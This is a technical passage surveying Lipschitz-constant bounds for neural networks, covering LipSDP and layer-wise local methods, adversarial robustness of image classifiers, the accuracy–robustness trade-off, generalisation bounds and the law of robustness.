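Semidefinite bounds avoid the search over on–off patterns. LipSDP, which Mahyar Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019, compares two arbitrary inputs that differ by Δx. Let Δv be the resulting difference in a unit's input and Δz the difference in its output. The slope of ReLU is never below 0 or above 1, so Δz lies between 0 and Δv, which is the same as saying

$$\Delta z\,(\Delta z-\Delta v)\le 0$$

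LipSDP keeps this one fact about each unit and discards the rest. It then looks for the smallest L, and a non-negative weight λ for each unit, such that

$$L^2\|\Delta x\|^2-\|\Delta y\|^2+\sum_i \lambda_i\,\Delta z_i(\Delta z_i-\Delta v_i)\ \ge\ 0$$

for every possible Δx and Δz, where Δy is the change in the network's output. In a real network the sum is never positive, so the first two terms must together be at least zero, which means that ‖Δy‖ is at most L‖Δx‖.

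In the two-unit network, Δv = Δx for both units and Δy = Δz₁ − Δz₂. With L = 1 and both weights equal to 2, the whole expression simplifies to

$$(\Delta x-\Delta z_1-\Delta z_2)^2$$

which is never negative. This proves that the constant is at most 1, with no need to check any pattern of units.

The relaxation lets every unit's slope vary independently between 0 and 1, so it allows combinations that no input can produce, such as the second unit on and the first off. These combinations don't raise the bound in this example, but they can make it too high in larger networks.

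Checking the inequality for all Δx and Δz means checking that a matrix with a row for every input and every hidden unit has no negative eigenvalues. In the timings reported in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, LipSDP took 3.8 seconds for 5 layers of 60 units and 417 seconds for 25 layers. The paper describes this growth as exponential in depth, though these timings are closer to cubic. Either way, large image networks are far too big for this method. A convolutional layer with 64 channels on a 32 × 32 image has 65,536 units, so that layer alone would give the matrix more than four billion entries.

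### Passing local information from layer to layer

The method in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* replaces the large matrix problem with a sequence of small ones and narrows the slope ranges as it goes. For a ball with a given centre and ℓ2 radius, it handles each layer as follows:

1. Bound how fast each unit's input can change as the network's input moves. In the first layer, this is the length of the unit's weight vector.
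2. Run the centre through the network to get each unit's value there, then add and subtract the bound times the radius to get a range.
3. Use the range to narrow the unit's possible slopes. A ReLU with an entirely positive range has slope 1, and one with an entirely negative range has slope 0.
4. Choose the weights λ for the layer by solving a small semidefinite problem, which involves only this layer's matrix, the next layer's matrix and a summary of everything before them.
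5. Update the summary, called the messenger matrix, which supplies the bounds for step 1 in the next layer.

For the two-unit network on the interval from 2 to 4, both weight vectors have length 1 and the units' values at the centre are 3 and 2. The values therefore range from 2 to 4 and from 1 to 3, which are both positive, so both slopes are exactly 1. When every slope in a layer is fixed, the method multiplies that layer's matrix into the next one. Here the result is 0, which is the true local constant.

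There are three versions: the accurate version chooses a separate λ for each unit, the fast version chooses one per layer, and the closed-form version replaces the semidefinite problem with a formula that gives looser bounds. For random networks with 70 layers of 120 units, the three took about 24 minutes, 6 minutes and 3.4 seconds on a laptop. All three give guaranteed upper bounds, but choosing the weights one layer at a time loses some accuracy. On 20 small random networks, with a ball of radius 1, even the accurate version gave a looser bound than LipSDP in 11 cases, although LipSDP was bounding the global constant. In some of the other cases the accurate version's bound was far tighter, for example 0.002 against 7.947 with 25 layers of 60 units.

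The benefit is clearest in small balls. For a random five-layer network, the product bound was 67 and the slope at the centre was 0.235. The accurate version gave 12.2 at radius 5, 1.61 at radius 1/5 and 0.235 at radius 1/625. At radius 1/625 the upper bound matches the slope at the centre, which is a lower bound, so the constant is known to three decimal places. For a 30-layer network, the bound fell from about 85,000 to 0.009 as the radius shrank from 1/5 to 1/25. A bound can therefore change from useless to nearly exact over a modest range of radii. These networks had random weights and only five inputs, so the radii at which the bound drops don't carry over to image classifiers.

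### Two MNIST networks at matched radii

*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* also compares two networks, each with three hidden layers of 128 units. One was trained normally. The other, which the paper calls robustly trained, was trained with Jacobian regularisation, a penalty on the size of the output's derivatives, but without adversarial training. Both reached at least 98% clean test accuracy. The paper used the fast version to bound the local constant in ℓ2 balls around 20 points, and a 40-step PGD attack with the same radius to measure the failure rate on test images. The bounds below are averages over the 20 points.

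| Radius | Bound, ordinary | Bound, regularised | Failures, ordinary | Failures, regularised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 78.7 | 60.0 | 9.65% | 4.25% |
| 1/8 | 78.6 | 58.3 | 2.94% | 2.26% |
| 1/32 | 56.8 | 49.8 | 2.11% | 1.94% |
| 1/128 | 25.9 | 17.2 | 1.99% | 1.88% |
| 1/256 | 17.5 | 7.4 | 1.95% | 1.87% |

The regularised network has the smaller bound and the lower failure rate at every radius, which fits the claim that smoother networks have higher robust test accuracy. But the differences in the bound and in the failure rate don't match in size. At radius 1/256 the ordinary network's bound is 2.4 times as high, yet the failure rates are almost equal, probably because most of these failures are images that the networks misclassify even without an attack. At radius 1/2 the ordinary network fails more than twice as often, but its bound is only 1.3 times as high. At this radius the bound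 is practically the same at all 20 points, so it no longer contains local information.

The comparison covers only two networks and includes no margins for the ordinary one, so it also can't rule out a difference in the scale of the logits. It provides little evidence about clean accuracy, which was about the same for both networks, and none about generalisation gaps.

For the regularised network, the paper reports certified distances calculated using the margin rule with its factor of √2. The average was 0.0122, about six times the 0.0020 that the product bound gives. PGD succeeded on only 4.25% of test images at radius 0.5, which is about 40 times the average certified distance. Part of this gap may come from the choice of points. The paper draws them from "the valid input region" of MNIST, which could mean random pixel values instead of digits, and the network may well have smaller margins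 on random inputs.

### What reaches the networks used in adversarial training

Experiments on adversarial training typically use convolutional networks such as ResNet-18. The product bound can be computed for networks of that size, but it is usually too loose to be informative. Jordan and Dimakis do not expect their exact method to scale to large image classifiers. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* leaves convolutional and residual networks to future work, but lists bound propagation, the approach behind FastLip, as a scalable way to get local bounds. Avant and Morgansen designed their method for networks as large as AlexNet and VGG-16, and they report bounds orders of magnitude tighter than the global product bound. Their analysis covers only networks whose layers form a simple chain, so it would need to be extended to handle the skip connections in a ResNet. Another option is to build bounds into training,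 but this changes the network being measured.

Most studies of adversarially trained networks rely on lower bounds on the constant, which can show that a network is rough but not that it is smooth. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues estimated the local Lipschitz constant at 425.71 for ordinary training and 26.23 for adversarial training.

Proving that the adversarially trained network is smoother on average over the same test images would require an upper bound on its average constant below 425.71, which is about 16 times the estimate. A good local method might achieve this. Proving that TRADES with β = 6, whose estimate is 13.05, is smoother than adversarial training would require an upper bound on the TRADES constant within about a factor of two of that estimate. Even on networks with 60 hidden units, two of the four guaranteed upper bounds that Jordan and Dimakis tested were too high by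 more than a factor of two.

The choice of norms makes either proof harder. Avant and Morgansen's bounds use ℓ2, and a guaranteed conversion to Yang and colleagues' norms would multiply them by the full factor of about 175. That could cancel the whole factor of 16, even if the ℓ2 bound were exact.

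## Can a locally smooth classifier be both accurate and robust on real images?

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues measured a clean test accuracy of 83.51% with adversarial training and 93.81% with ordinary training. Researchers disagree about whether this trade-off between accuracy and robustness is inherent in the task. It would be if some pictures of cats and dogs were so alike that a small perturbation could turn one into the other. No classifier, however smooth, could then label both correctly under all perturbations of that size.

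### How far apart the classes are

Yang and colleagues call a dataset r-separated if any two examples of different classes are at least 2r apart. Balls of radius r around examples of different classes then don't overlap, except possibly at their edges. So if the smallest distance between classes is more than 2ε, a classifier can exist that labels every example correctly under any attack of radius ε. For every training and test image, they found the nearest training image with a different label, measured in ℓ∞.

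| Dataset | Attack radius ε | 2ε | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

All the distances exceed 2ε, though SVHN's does so by only half. Two of the distances were calculated after removing a few images. The SVHN training set contains one picture twice, labelled once as 1 and once as 5, and another image that is very noisy. Removing these three of the 73,257 examples gives the distance of 0.094. Restricted ImageNet has three such duplicated pictures and two very noisy ones. No classifier can label both copies of such a picture correctly, but so few images would barely change the best possible accuracy.

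A bigger concern is that two CIFAR-10 photographs count as 0.212 apart in ℓ∞ distance even if only one of their 3,072 values differs by that much. When Yang and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels, the smallest distance between differently labelled training images fell only to 0.125, which is still twice 2ε. CIFAR-10 would therefore count as separated at the usual attack radius even if its labels meant nothing, so its separation mainly shows that the dataset contains no near-duplicates.

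### The existence theorem

Suppose a data distribution is r-separated. Yang and colleagues prove that there is then a function, 1/r-locally Lipschitz around every example, that gives a classifier with 100% clean accuracy and 100% robust accuracy at radius r. Let X⁽ⁱ⁾ be the set of all inputs of class i that can occur. The function has one output per class, the scaled distance from x to the nearest member of that class:

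$$f_i(x)=\frac{1}{r}\,\mathrm{dist}\big(x,X^{(i)}\big)$$

The classifier picks the class with the lowest output. The proof has three steps.

1. Moving from x to x′ changes the distance to any class by at most ‖x − x′‖, by the triangle inequality. Each output therefore changes by at most ‖x − x′‖/r, so its Lipschitz constant is at most 1/r.
2. If x is an example of class y, its distance to its own class is zero, so f_y(x) = 0. Every other class is at least 2r away, so every other output is at least 2.
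3. If x moves by less than r, the output for class y stays below 1 and all the others stay above 1. The classifier still picks y.

For example, suppose one class contains all numbers up to 0 and the other contains all numbers from 1 upwards, so that r = 0.5. At 0 the outputs are 0 and 2. At 0.4 they are 0.8 and 1.2, so the prediction is still correct. The outputs tie at 0.5.

Step 1 doesn't use the ball, so 1/r also bounds the function's global Lipschitz constant. This bound isn't especially small. For the CIFAR-10 images, r is 0.106, so each output can have a slope of up to 9.4, and all ten together up to 94 in the ℓ1 norm. The estimate for the adversarially trained network was 26.23, well below that limit, but the network doesn't give the correct class a lead of 2 on every test image.

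### The case for an inherent trade-off

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a distribution for which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label y is +1 or −1. Each input has one strong feature, which equals y with probability p, say 95%, and −y otherwise. It also has d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

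Take d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. A single weak feature says almost nothing about the label, but the average of all of them has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is right more than 99% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 2η, or 0.06, can move that mean to −0.03y, and the sign is then wrong more than 99% of the time. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most

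$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

against attacks of radius 2η or more. With p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy. Using only the strong feature gives 95% for both. More training data cannot help, because the limit comes from the distribution itself.

The two theorems don't contradict each other, because they make different assumptions about which inputs can occur. Yang and colleagues assume that inputs from different classes lie at least 2r apart. In Tsipras and colleagues' distribution, the strong feature is sometimes wrong and the weak features are normally distributed, so they can take any value. The same input can therefore come from either class, and no positive r satisfies Yang and colleagues' assumption. Tsipras and colleagues' attacker can also move each weak feature by the whole distance between the class means. On the four image datasets,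 ε is less than half the smallest distance between classes.

It is less clear which assumption fits photographs. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured finite datasets, not the underlying distribution. They argue that any close pairs are too rare to appear in the test sets, so high accuracy and robustness should still be possible there. But a sample from the distribution above would almost certainly contain no close pairs either. For two inputs of opposite classes, the difference in any one weak feature is below 1 with probability about 0.52, so the chance that all 10,000 differences are below 1 is about 0.52^10,000. In a sample of 50,000 inputs, the classes would almost certainly be more than 1 apart, over 16 times the attack radius, even though no classifier can be both accurate and robust on new inputs.

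Human vision is better evidence that the trade-off isn't inherent. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, treat it as proof that accurate, robust classifiers exist for many image tasks, since people label photographs correctly even after small perturbations. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated this argument, pointing out that networks beat people on some benchmarks, possibly by using brittle features that people ignore. If so, a robust classifier may be able to match human accuracy but not the accuracy of the best ordinary network.

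Estimates of the limit disagree. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) estimates that overlap between classes makes a robust error of 25.0% to 32.7% unavoidable on CIFAR-10, at a radius of only 2/255, and on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures. Yang and colleagues cite optimal transport calculations that put the unavoidable error on standard datasets at zero for typical radii. The sampled images don't overlap, so any estimate above zero must rely on assumptions about unsampled images.

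### From all possible images to a finite set

Computing the theorem's function requires every possible input of each class. With a finite training set, the obvious substitute is the distance to the nearest training example of each class, which gives the nearest-neighbour classifier. A NeurIPS reviewer objected that such a classifier would need all the training data at test time. Yang and colleagues agreed in their published response, but said they never intended the construction for practical use and meant it only to establish that separated data have no intrinsic trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

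Storage aside, a nearest-neighbour classifier would probably also be inaccurate. On CIFAR-10, the average ℓ∞ distance from a test image to the nearest training image with a different label is 0.479. With random labels it is 0.475, which is close to the distance to the nearest image of any class, because about nine in ten training images then have a different label from the test image regardless of what they show. Images of the same class are therefore hardly closer to each other in ℓ∞ than images of different classes, so the nearest neighbour of a new cat image may well be a dog.

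To check that neural networks can represent an accurate and robust classifier, Yang and colleagues trained standard architectures with access to the test set, using RST with λ = 2. At the usual attack radii, robust accuracy was 99.98% on MNIST, 99.90% on SVHN and 99.99% on CIFAR-10, and clean accuracy was at least 99.99% on all three. They report no such network for Restricted ImageNet. Without access to the test set, the same method reached 41.75% robust test accuracy on CIFAR-10. These results show that neither the architecture nor the optimiser rules out near-perfect robustness to the attack on these images. But the test images had become training data, so the results don't show that a network could reach that accuracy on unseen images. Yang and colleagues don't say whether the networks also had to fit the original training images, which would have been harder.

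A network can robustly fit known images even when their labels are random. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) proves that for N separated examples of two classes in d dimensions, with arbitrary labels, a ReLU network with roughly N × d weights, up to logarithmic factors, can classify every example correctly within a ball of radius up to a quarter of the distance between the classes. (*The Cost of Robustness* (2025) works on tightening such weight counts.) A network that robustly fitted random labels would do no better than guessing on new images.

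### Whether real images are separated

The same reviewer also objected that well-separated classes do not exist in the real world, where lighting and lenses vary and objects partly hide one another. The reply, published by NeurIPS, was that this confuses separation with clustering. Poor lighting can spread out the images of one class, but r-separation only requires them to be far enough from images of other classes. In the reply's example from Restricted ImageNet, a picture of a turtle still looks much more like a turtle than a fish after being moved towards a picture of a fish by twice the attack radius. Where classes do overlap, the reply suggests removing training examples until the classes are separated, with some loss of accuracy.

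The distinction is correct, but it doesn't address the point about hidden objects. If a photograph shows a cat half behind a dog, the right label may be unclear even without an attack. Yang and colleagues themselves warn that curated benchmarks may give a false sense of security. The reviewer raised the paper's score after reading the reply but noted that it resolved only some of the concerns.

### Whether a learner can find the classifier

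Later theoretical work assumes separation. *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (2024), for instance, uses it to guarantee that a robust classifier exists. Prach and Lampert give an example that shows why existence may not be enough. Each input has many coordinates that are +1 or −1, and the label is an arbitrary function of them. Another coordinate equals the label times a tiny number.

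An ordinary learner can read the label from the sign of the tiny coordinate and get 100% clean test accuracy. An attacker can set that coordinate to zero, so a robust learner has to know the arbitrary function, and it can only guess for any combination of +1s and −1s missing from the training set. With 50,000 training examples, 23 coordinates in total are enough to keep every learning algorithm below 51% robust test accuracy, averaged over the possible functions. Yet inputs with different labels are well separated. They differ in at least one ±1 coordinate, so they are at least 2 apart, and the theorem of Yang and colleagues gives a perfect classifier with r = 1 and a Lipschitz constant of 1.

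CIFAR-10 partly resembles this example. Prach and Lampert split the images into 3,072 principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. The components after the first 512 hold only about 2% of the variance, but an ordinary network trained on them alone reached about 85% clean test accuracy. The first 16 hold about 72% of the variance, but an ordinary network trained on them alone reached only about 43%. With both sets of components, clean test accuracy was 86% but robust test accuracy was 35%, at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. Much of what helps a network classify new images is therefore so faint that an attacker can erase it. The resemblance is only partial because a network trained on all the components reached 61.7% robust test accuracy.

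Li and colleagues show that low robust test error can require a network whose size grows exponentially with the dimension, even if a flat boundary separates the classes. This is a worst case, and photographs may be easier. In *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2020) find that robust linear classification can need more data as the dimension grows if the classes are barely far enough apart to allow it, but not if they are clearly farther apart.

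The most direct test is to build smoothness into a network and measure its robust accuracy on test images. Prach and Lampert did this with networks in which every layer has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of at most 1. After 3,000 epochs of training without data augmentation, a fully connected network of this kind had almost perfect certified robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, even at an ℓ2 radius of 1. It was therefore smooth everywhere and had large margins on its training data, much like the theorem's function. Its accuracy on test images was far lower at every radius.

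Each doubling of the training set added about five percentage points of certified robust test accuracy, which supports the view that the difficulty lies in learning rather than in the images. It is less clear whether more data would recover the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training. Raghunathan and colleagues found that more data reduced this drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10, but Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean test accuracy when training examples were few, especially on MNIST, and reduced it on the full datasets.

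## Do generalisation bounds say that smoother networks have smaller gaps?

A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits how far a learned classifier's test error can exceed its training error, with a stated probability over the random choice of training examples. This difference is the clean gap or, when an attacker perturbs the inputs, the robust gap. The bound applies to the classifier a learner finds, whereas a smooth and accurate classifier may exist even if no learner can find it from the available data.

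### The linear case

A linear classifier predicts a class from the sign of a score w · x. As in the earlier example with two inputs, the score's ℓ2 Lipschitz constant L is the length of w, and x lies exactly |w · x|/L from the decision boundary. If every training example is on the correct side with |w · x| at least 1, every example lies at least 1/L from the boundary. A smaller L then guarantees a larger minimum distance, which linear theory calls the margin.

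Suppose there are n training examples and no input is longer than R. With probability at least 95%, every linear classifier with constant at most L satisfies

$$\text{test error}\ \le\ \text{share of training scores below 1}\ +\ \frac{2LR}{\sqrt n}\ +\ \sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}}$$

where scores on the wrong side count as negative. With 50,000 examples, R = 1 and all training scores at least 1, the clean test error is at most 9.5% for L = 10 and 5.0% for L = 5. The number of input dimensions doesn't appear. The required score of 1 matters, because otherwise one could lower L simply by shrinking all the weights.

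The bound changes little under an ℓ2 attack. A perturbation of size ε lowers a score by at most εL, so the formula also limits robust test error if attacked scores replace clean ones and R + ε replaces R. Under ℓ∞, the Lipschitz constant can be √d times as large for d-dimensional inputs, so the bound depends on d. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 result by Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett that robust bounds cannot avoid such a dependence without extra structure.

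### Matching coin flips

The middle term of the formula comes from Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit pure noise. Replace each training label with a coin flip σ of +1 or −1, find the function whose outputs agree best with the flips, and average the agreement over all possible flips:

$$\mathcal R=\mathbb E\Big[\sup_f\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i f(x_i)\Big]$$

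For functions with outputs between −1 and 1, a complexity near 0 means the class cannot fit noise, while a complexity of 1 means it can fit any labels, so a good fit to the real labels is no evidence of a real pattern. The gap of every function in the class is at most twice the complexity of the class's losses, plus a small term that allows for an unrepresentative sample.

For linear classifiers, the best w has length L and points along the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its coin flip. Much of that sum cancels, so its typical length is at most R√n instead of Rn. Multiplying by L and dividing by n gives a bound of LR/√n.

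Networks are too complicated for a direct calculation, so many proofs count functions instead. The covering number N is the smallest number of functions such that every function in the class is within η of one of them. The chance that a fixed function agrees well with the coin flips falls exponentially as n grows, so N functions have a complexity of at most about √(2 ln N / n). Extending this bound to the whole class adds at most η. The bound is therefore small only if n is much larger than ln N.

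### All smooth functions at once

More and colleagues use three steps to bound the covering number of the set of all functions with outputs between −1 and 1 and an ℓ2 constant of at most L on a region of diameter D.

1. Spread points over the region so that no input is more than η/(8L) from one of them. The function's value at a point then fixes its values nearby to within η/8.
2. Round the value at each point to a grid with spacing η/4.
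3. Neighbouring points have similar values, so given the rounded value at one point, the next has at most five possibilities.

The covering number is thus roughly 5 raised to the number of points, and in d dimensions

$$\ln N\ \le\ c_d\Big(\frac{1+LD}{\eta}\Big)^d$$

On a line, halving the spacing between points doubles their number. In 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, it multiplies their number by 2^3,072, which has 925 digits.

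The resulting limit on the complexity is of order LD/n^(1/d), so it shrinks in proportion to L. But for 50,000 images n^(1/d) is only 1.0035, so using all of them lowers the limit by less than 0.4% compared with using one. Ignoring constants, the limit falls below 1 only if LD is below about 1, which means that the function changes by less than half its range across the input space. Photographs may occupy a surface with far fewer dimensions. If that surface had 20 dimensions, the 50,000 images would lower the limit by 42%, but halving it again would take about a million times as many images.

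Apart from the problem with the proof, knowing only that a function has an ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant of 16 does not rule out that it has fitted noise. Even with Yang and colleagues' random labels, CIFAR-10 training images with different labels are at least 0.125 apart in ℓ∞. For any division of those labels into two groups, a function with a constant of 2/0.125 = 16 can therefore output −1 on one group's images and +1 on the other's.

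*Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust* (Finlay, Calder and colleagues, 2018) studies functions that minimise the training loss plus a penalty on the Lipschitz constant. Finlay and colleagues prove that as the training set grows, these functions converge to the minimisers of a corresponding objective for unlimited data. The rate of convergence does not depend on the number of layers, but they acknowledge that it slows as the number of dimensions grows. The theorem also assumes an exact minimum, which network training may not reach.

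Adding an attacker barely changes bounds of this kind. More and colleagues consider the highest value f⁺(x) and the lowest value f⁻(x) that a function f takes in the ball around x. If f has Lipschitz constant L, so do f⁺ and f⁻. The worst squared loss in the ball is the larger of the losses at f⁺(x) and f⁻(x), and they use this fact to show that the robust losses are at most twice as complex as the clean ones. The bound on the robust gap is therefore of the same order as the bound on the clean gap, and it is just as uninformative for images.

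### Smoothness near the training data

Adversarial training flattens a network in small balls, not everywhere, so a bound that needs only local smoothness would fit better. *Robustness and Generalization* has one. Divide the input space into cells, and combine each cell with each possible label to get K cells in all. Suppose that whenever a training example and a new example fall in the same cell, their losses differ by at most a. If no loss exceeds 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ

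$$\text{gap}\ \le\ a+\sqrt{\frac{2K\ln 2+2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

A lower local Lipschitz constant makes a smaller, or allows larger cells for the same a. But with 50,000 examples, the square root exceeds 1 once the number of cells, K, passes about 36,000. Dividing the brightness range in two for only 16 of the 3,072 pixel values gives 65,536 cells. Keeping K low enough would therefore require very large cells, while adversarial training encourages flatness only within 0.031 of each training image. A CIFAR-10 test image is typically around 0.47 from the nearest training image in ℓ∞, about 15 times that distance, so flatness around training images implies nothing directly about test images. If smooth networks have smaller gaps, it must be because the training that flattened them near the training images also affected the rest of the function.

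Jacobian bounds use the network's slopes instead of cells of fixed size. In *The Price of Robustness*, Von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) mention a 2017 bound by Jure Sokolić and colleagues that gets smaller as the smallest distance from a training example to the decision boundary grows. This distance is guaranteed to be large if the Jacobians around the training examples are small and the margins are large. The bound does not grow with depth or width, but it relies on covering the data with small balls, so it is informative only if the data have few dimensions.

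*Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors* (Muthukumar and Sulam, 2022) describes two other bounds that use the data. The first is smaller when the Jacobians inside the network are small, and it avoids the exponential growth with depth that many bounds have. It covers only clean data and networks with smooth activations, which excludes ReLU. The second assumes that small random changes to the weights do not change which units are on. It depends inversely on the smallest absolute input to any unit, so a single unit close to switching can make the bound useless.

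### Layer norms, and units that stay off

Many bounds for networks replace the Lipschitz constant with the product of the layers' norms and divide it by the margin. Peter Bartlett, Dylan Foster and Matus Telgarsky proved a well-known version in 2017. It limits clean test error by the share of training examples with a margin below γ, plus a term of the order of

$$\frac{R}{\gamma\sqrt n}\prod_k\|W_k\|$$

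times a further factor that depends on the weights. The division by γ cancels the arbitrary scale of the logits, as in the linear case. The product is the difficulty. For the ten-layer MNIST network of Scaman and Virmaux it was 4.5 million. With 60,000 training images, the margins would have to exceed 18,000 times the length of the input to bring even the displayed term below 1. The steepest slope that random search found in that network was 108, which makes such margins very unlikely.

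Muthukumar and Sulam reduce the product using what they call sparse local Lipschitzness. Like the local bounds described earlier, it leaves out ReLU units that stay off near a given input, which lowers the layers' norms. In their MNIST example, at most half the units in each layer were on for any test image. For typical settings, they report a Lipschitz constant two to three times lower than the global one.

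Their generalisation bound, however, uses smoothness with respect to the weights, not the inputs. It asks how far the output can move when the weights change slightly and an attacker perturbs the input at the same time. The proof needs this because it covers the class of networks with a finite set, and a network must behave much like its nearest neighbour in that set. With p weights, robust test error exceeds the robust margin loss on the training set by at most about

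$$\sqrt{\frac pn}+\frac{1+\varepsilon}{\gamma n}\prod_k s_k$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. Here s_k limits the norm of layer k without the units that stay off. The theorem covers fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms under ℓ2 attacks, and needs a second, unlabelled sample as large as the training set.

Smoothness affects the bound only through the product, which is divided by n. The attack radius also appears only there, so its effect shrinks as 1/n, compared with 1/√n in earlier robust bounds. The other term doesn't depend on smoothness, and for most networks it is too large for the bound to be informative. A network with 784 inputs, three hidden layers of 128 units and ten outputs has 134,400 weights, so √(p/n) is 1.5 on MNIST. For a network with 11 million weights, about as many as ResNet-18, and 50,000 images, it is 15. Muthukumar and Sulam acknowledge that their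 bound is vacuous when weights far outnumber examples. They attribute this to the proof technique and conjecture that other methods could remove the dependence on network size.

### The law of robustness

A different line of theory starts from networks that fit their training data too well. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that fitting noisy data smoothly takes about d times as many parameters as merely fitting them. In the form that *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) gives, any function with p parameters whose training loss is below the noise level by ε satisfies, up to logarithms,

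$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \gtrsim\ \varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

The noise level is the loss that remains even for the best possible prediction, because the labels are partly random. The main assumption is isoperimetry, a property of the input distribution. For every bounded function with constant L,

$$P\big(|f(x)-\mathbb E f|\ge t\big)\ \le\ 2\exp\Big(-\frac{d\,t^2}{2cL^2}\Big)$$

In high dimensions, a smooth function takes nearly the same value at almost every input if the inputs follow a distribution such as a Gaussian or the uniform distribution on a sphere.

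The law follows from comparing the chance that one function fits the noise with the number of functions in the class. A function whose training error is below the noise level must have fluctuations that match the random part of the labels. A smooth function's fluctuations are small, typically about L√(c/d), so the chance that one fixed function matches the noise on n examples is roughly exp(−ndε²/(cL²)). A class with p parameters contains, at finite precision, about e^p distinct functions. One of them can be expected to match the noise only if p is at least about ndε²/(cL²), and solving for L gives the law with c included.

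For CIFAR-10, nd is about 154 million. About 50,000 parameters would be enough to fit the labels, but fitting noise with a Lipschitz constant of order 1 would take about 154 million. With ResNet-18's 11 million parameters, the Lipschitz constant would have to be at least about 3.7ε. This figure assumes that inputs have a typical length of 1, that c is close to 1, and that the bound has no other constant factors.

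Real images probably have a much larger c. Prach and Lampert found that 16 of the 3,072 principal components hold about 72% of CIFAR-10's variance, so at least one of them holds 4.5% or more. Under isoperimetry, no direction can hold more than about 4c/d of the total, so c must be at least about 35. With c = 35, nd/c is 4.4 million, which is fewer than the number of weights in ResNet-18, so the law would allow that network to fit noise with a Lipschitz constant below ε. The theorem also covers mixtures of isoperimetric distributions, and images might be such a mixture with a smaller c. Von Berg and colleagues consider it open whether real data have the required structure.

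Bubeck and Sellke also interpret the law as an improved generalisation bound for smooth functions. A class with p parameters and Lipschitz constants of at most L has a complexity of roughly L√(cp/(nd)), compared with √(p/n) when smoothness is ignored. With 11 million parameters and the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, the first expression is 0.27L for c = 1 and 1.6L for c = 35. This bound is closer to being informative than the other network bounds above, and it favours smoother functions. But it requires a low global Lipschitz constant, and adversarial training targets the local one.

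The law is far weaker without isoperimetry. In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) prove two lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant for arbitrary data in a bounded region, where n is the number of examples, p the number of parameters and d the dimension of the data. The first is of order √(n/p), which is below 1 once a network has more parameters than examples. The second is of order n^(1/d) and applies to networks of any size, but it is practically 1 for CIFAR-10. It forces the constant to grow without limit only when n grows faster than exponentially with d. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* relaxes the original assumptions one at a time, including that the function has a single output and that the examples are independent.

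### Distance to the boundary instead of slope

Because the Lipschitz constant depends on the scale of the scores, von Berg and colleagues replace it with class stability S, the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. For a finite class of classifiers that all have stability above S, under isoperimetry and mild conditions on the classes' shapes, the complexity is at most a constant times the largest of

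$$\frac1{\sqrt n},\qquad \frac{\sqrt c}{S}\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal F|}{nd}},\qquad 2\exp\Big(-\frac{dS^2}{8c}\Big)$$

Here |F| is the number of classifiers, and its logarithm has the same role as the parameter count p. Doubling the average distance to the boundary halves the middle term. For networks with continuous weights, they use a stricter measure, the average size of the score divided by the global Lipschitz constant. The margin rule implies that this ratio never exceeds S.

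The same proof gives a law of robustness for classifiers. If the best classifier in the class has an error rate of at least ε, then any classifier in the class whose training error is ε below that rate must have a decision boundary that is close to the inputs on average, unless p is of the order of nd. Both results concern clean error, even though S measures robustness. Their constants are unspecified, so the formulas show how gaps scale but do not give the gap in percentage points for a particular network.

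In the accompanying experiments, von Berg and colleagues used ordinary training on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their fully connected networks had 128 to 2,048 units per layer and were trained to at least 99% training accuracy. On CIFAR-10, stability and the score-to-constant ratio rose with width in much the same way as clean test accuracy. Because training accuracy was nearly fixed, the rise in test accuracy means that the clean gap shrank. But width could have caused both the smaller gap and the rise in stability and the ratio, and test accuracy was only around 50%. On synthetic Gaussian data with large variance, stability fell in the widest networks, which suggests that the assumption about the data matters in practice.

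### A gap that smoothness cannot remove

Bubeck and Sellke left open how their law relates to robust generalisation. More and colleagues partly answer this with a lower bound on the robust gap for a function with outputs between −1 and 1, under squared loss. Let σ² be the noise level, ρ the ℓ2 radius of the attack and L the Lipschitz constant.

1. At an attacked training input, the prediction moves by at most Lρ, so its error is at most the clean error plus Lρ.
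2. Squaring and averaging over the training set, the robust training loss is at most (√(clean training loss) + Lρ)².
3. No function can have an expected test loss below σ², and an attack cannot lower it.

Subtracting gives

$$\text{robust gap}\ \ge\ \sigma^2-\big(\sqrt{\text{clean training loss}}+L\rho\big)^2$$

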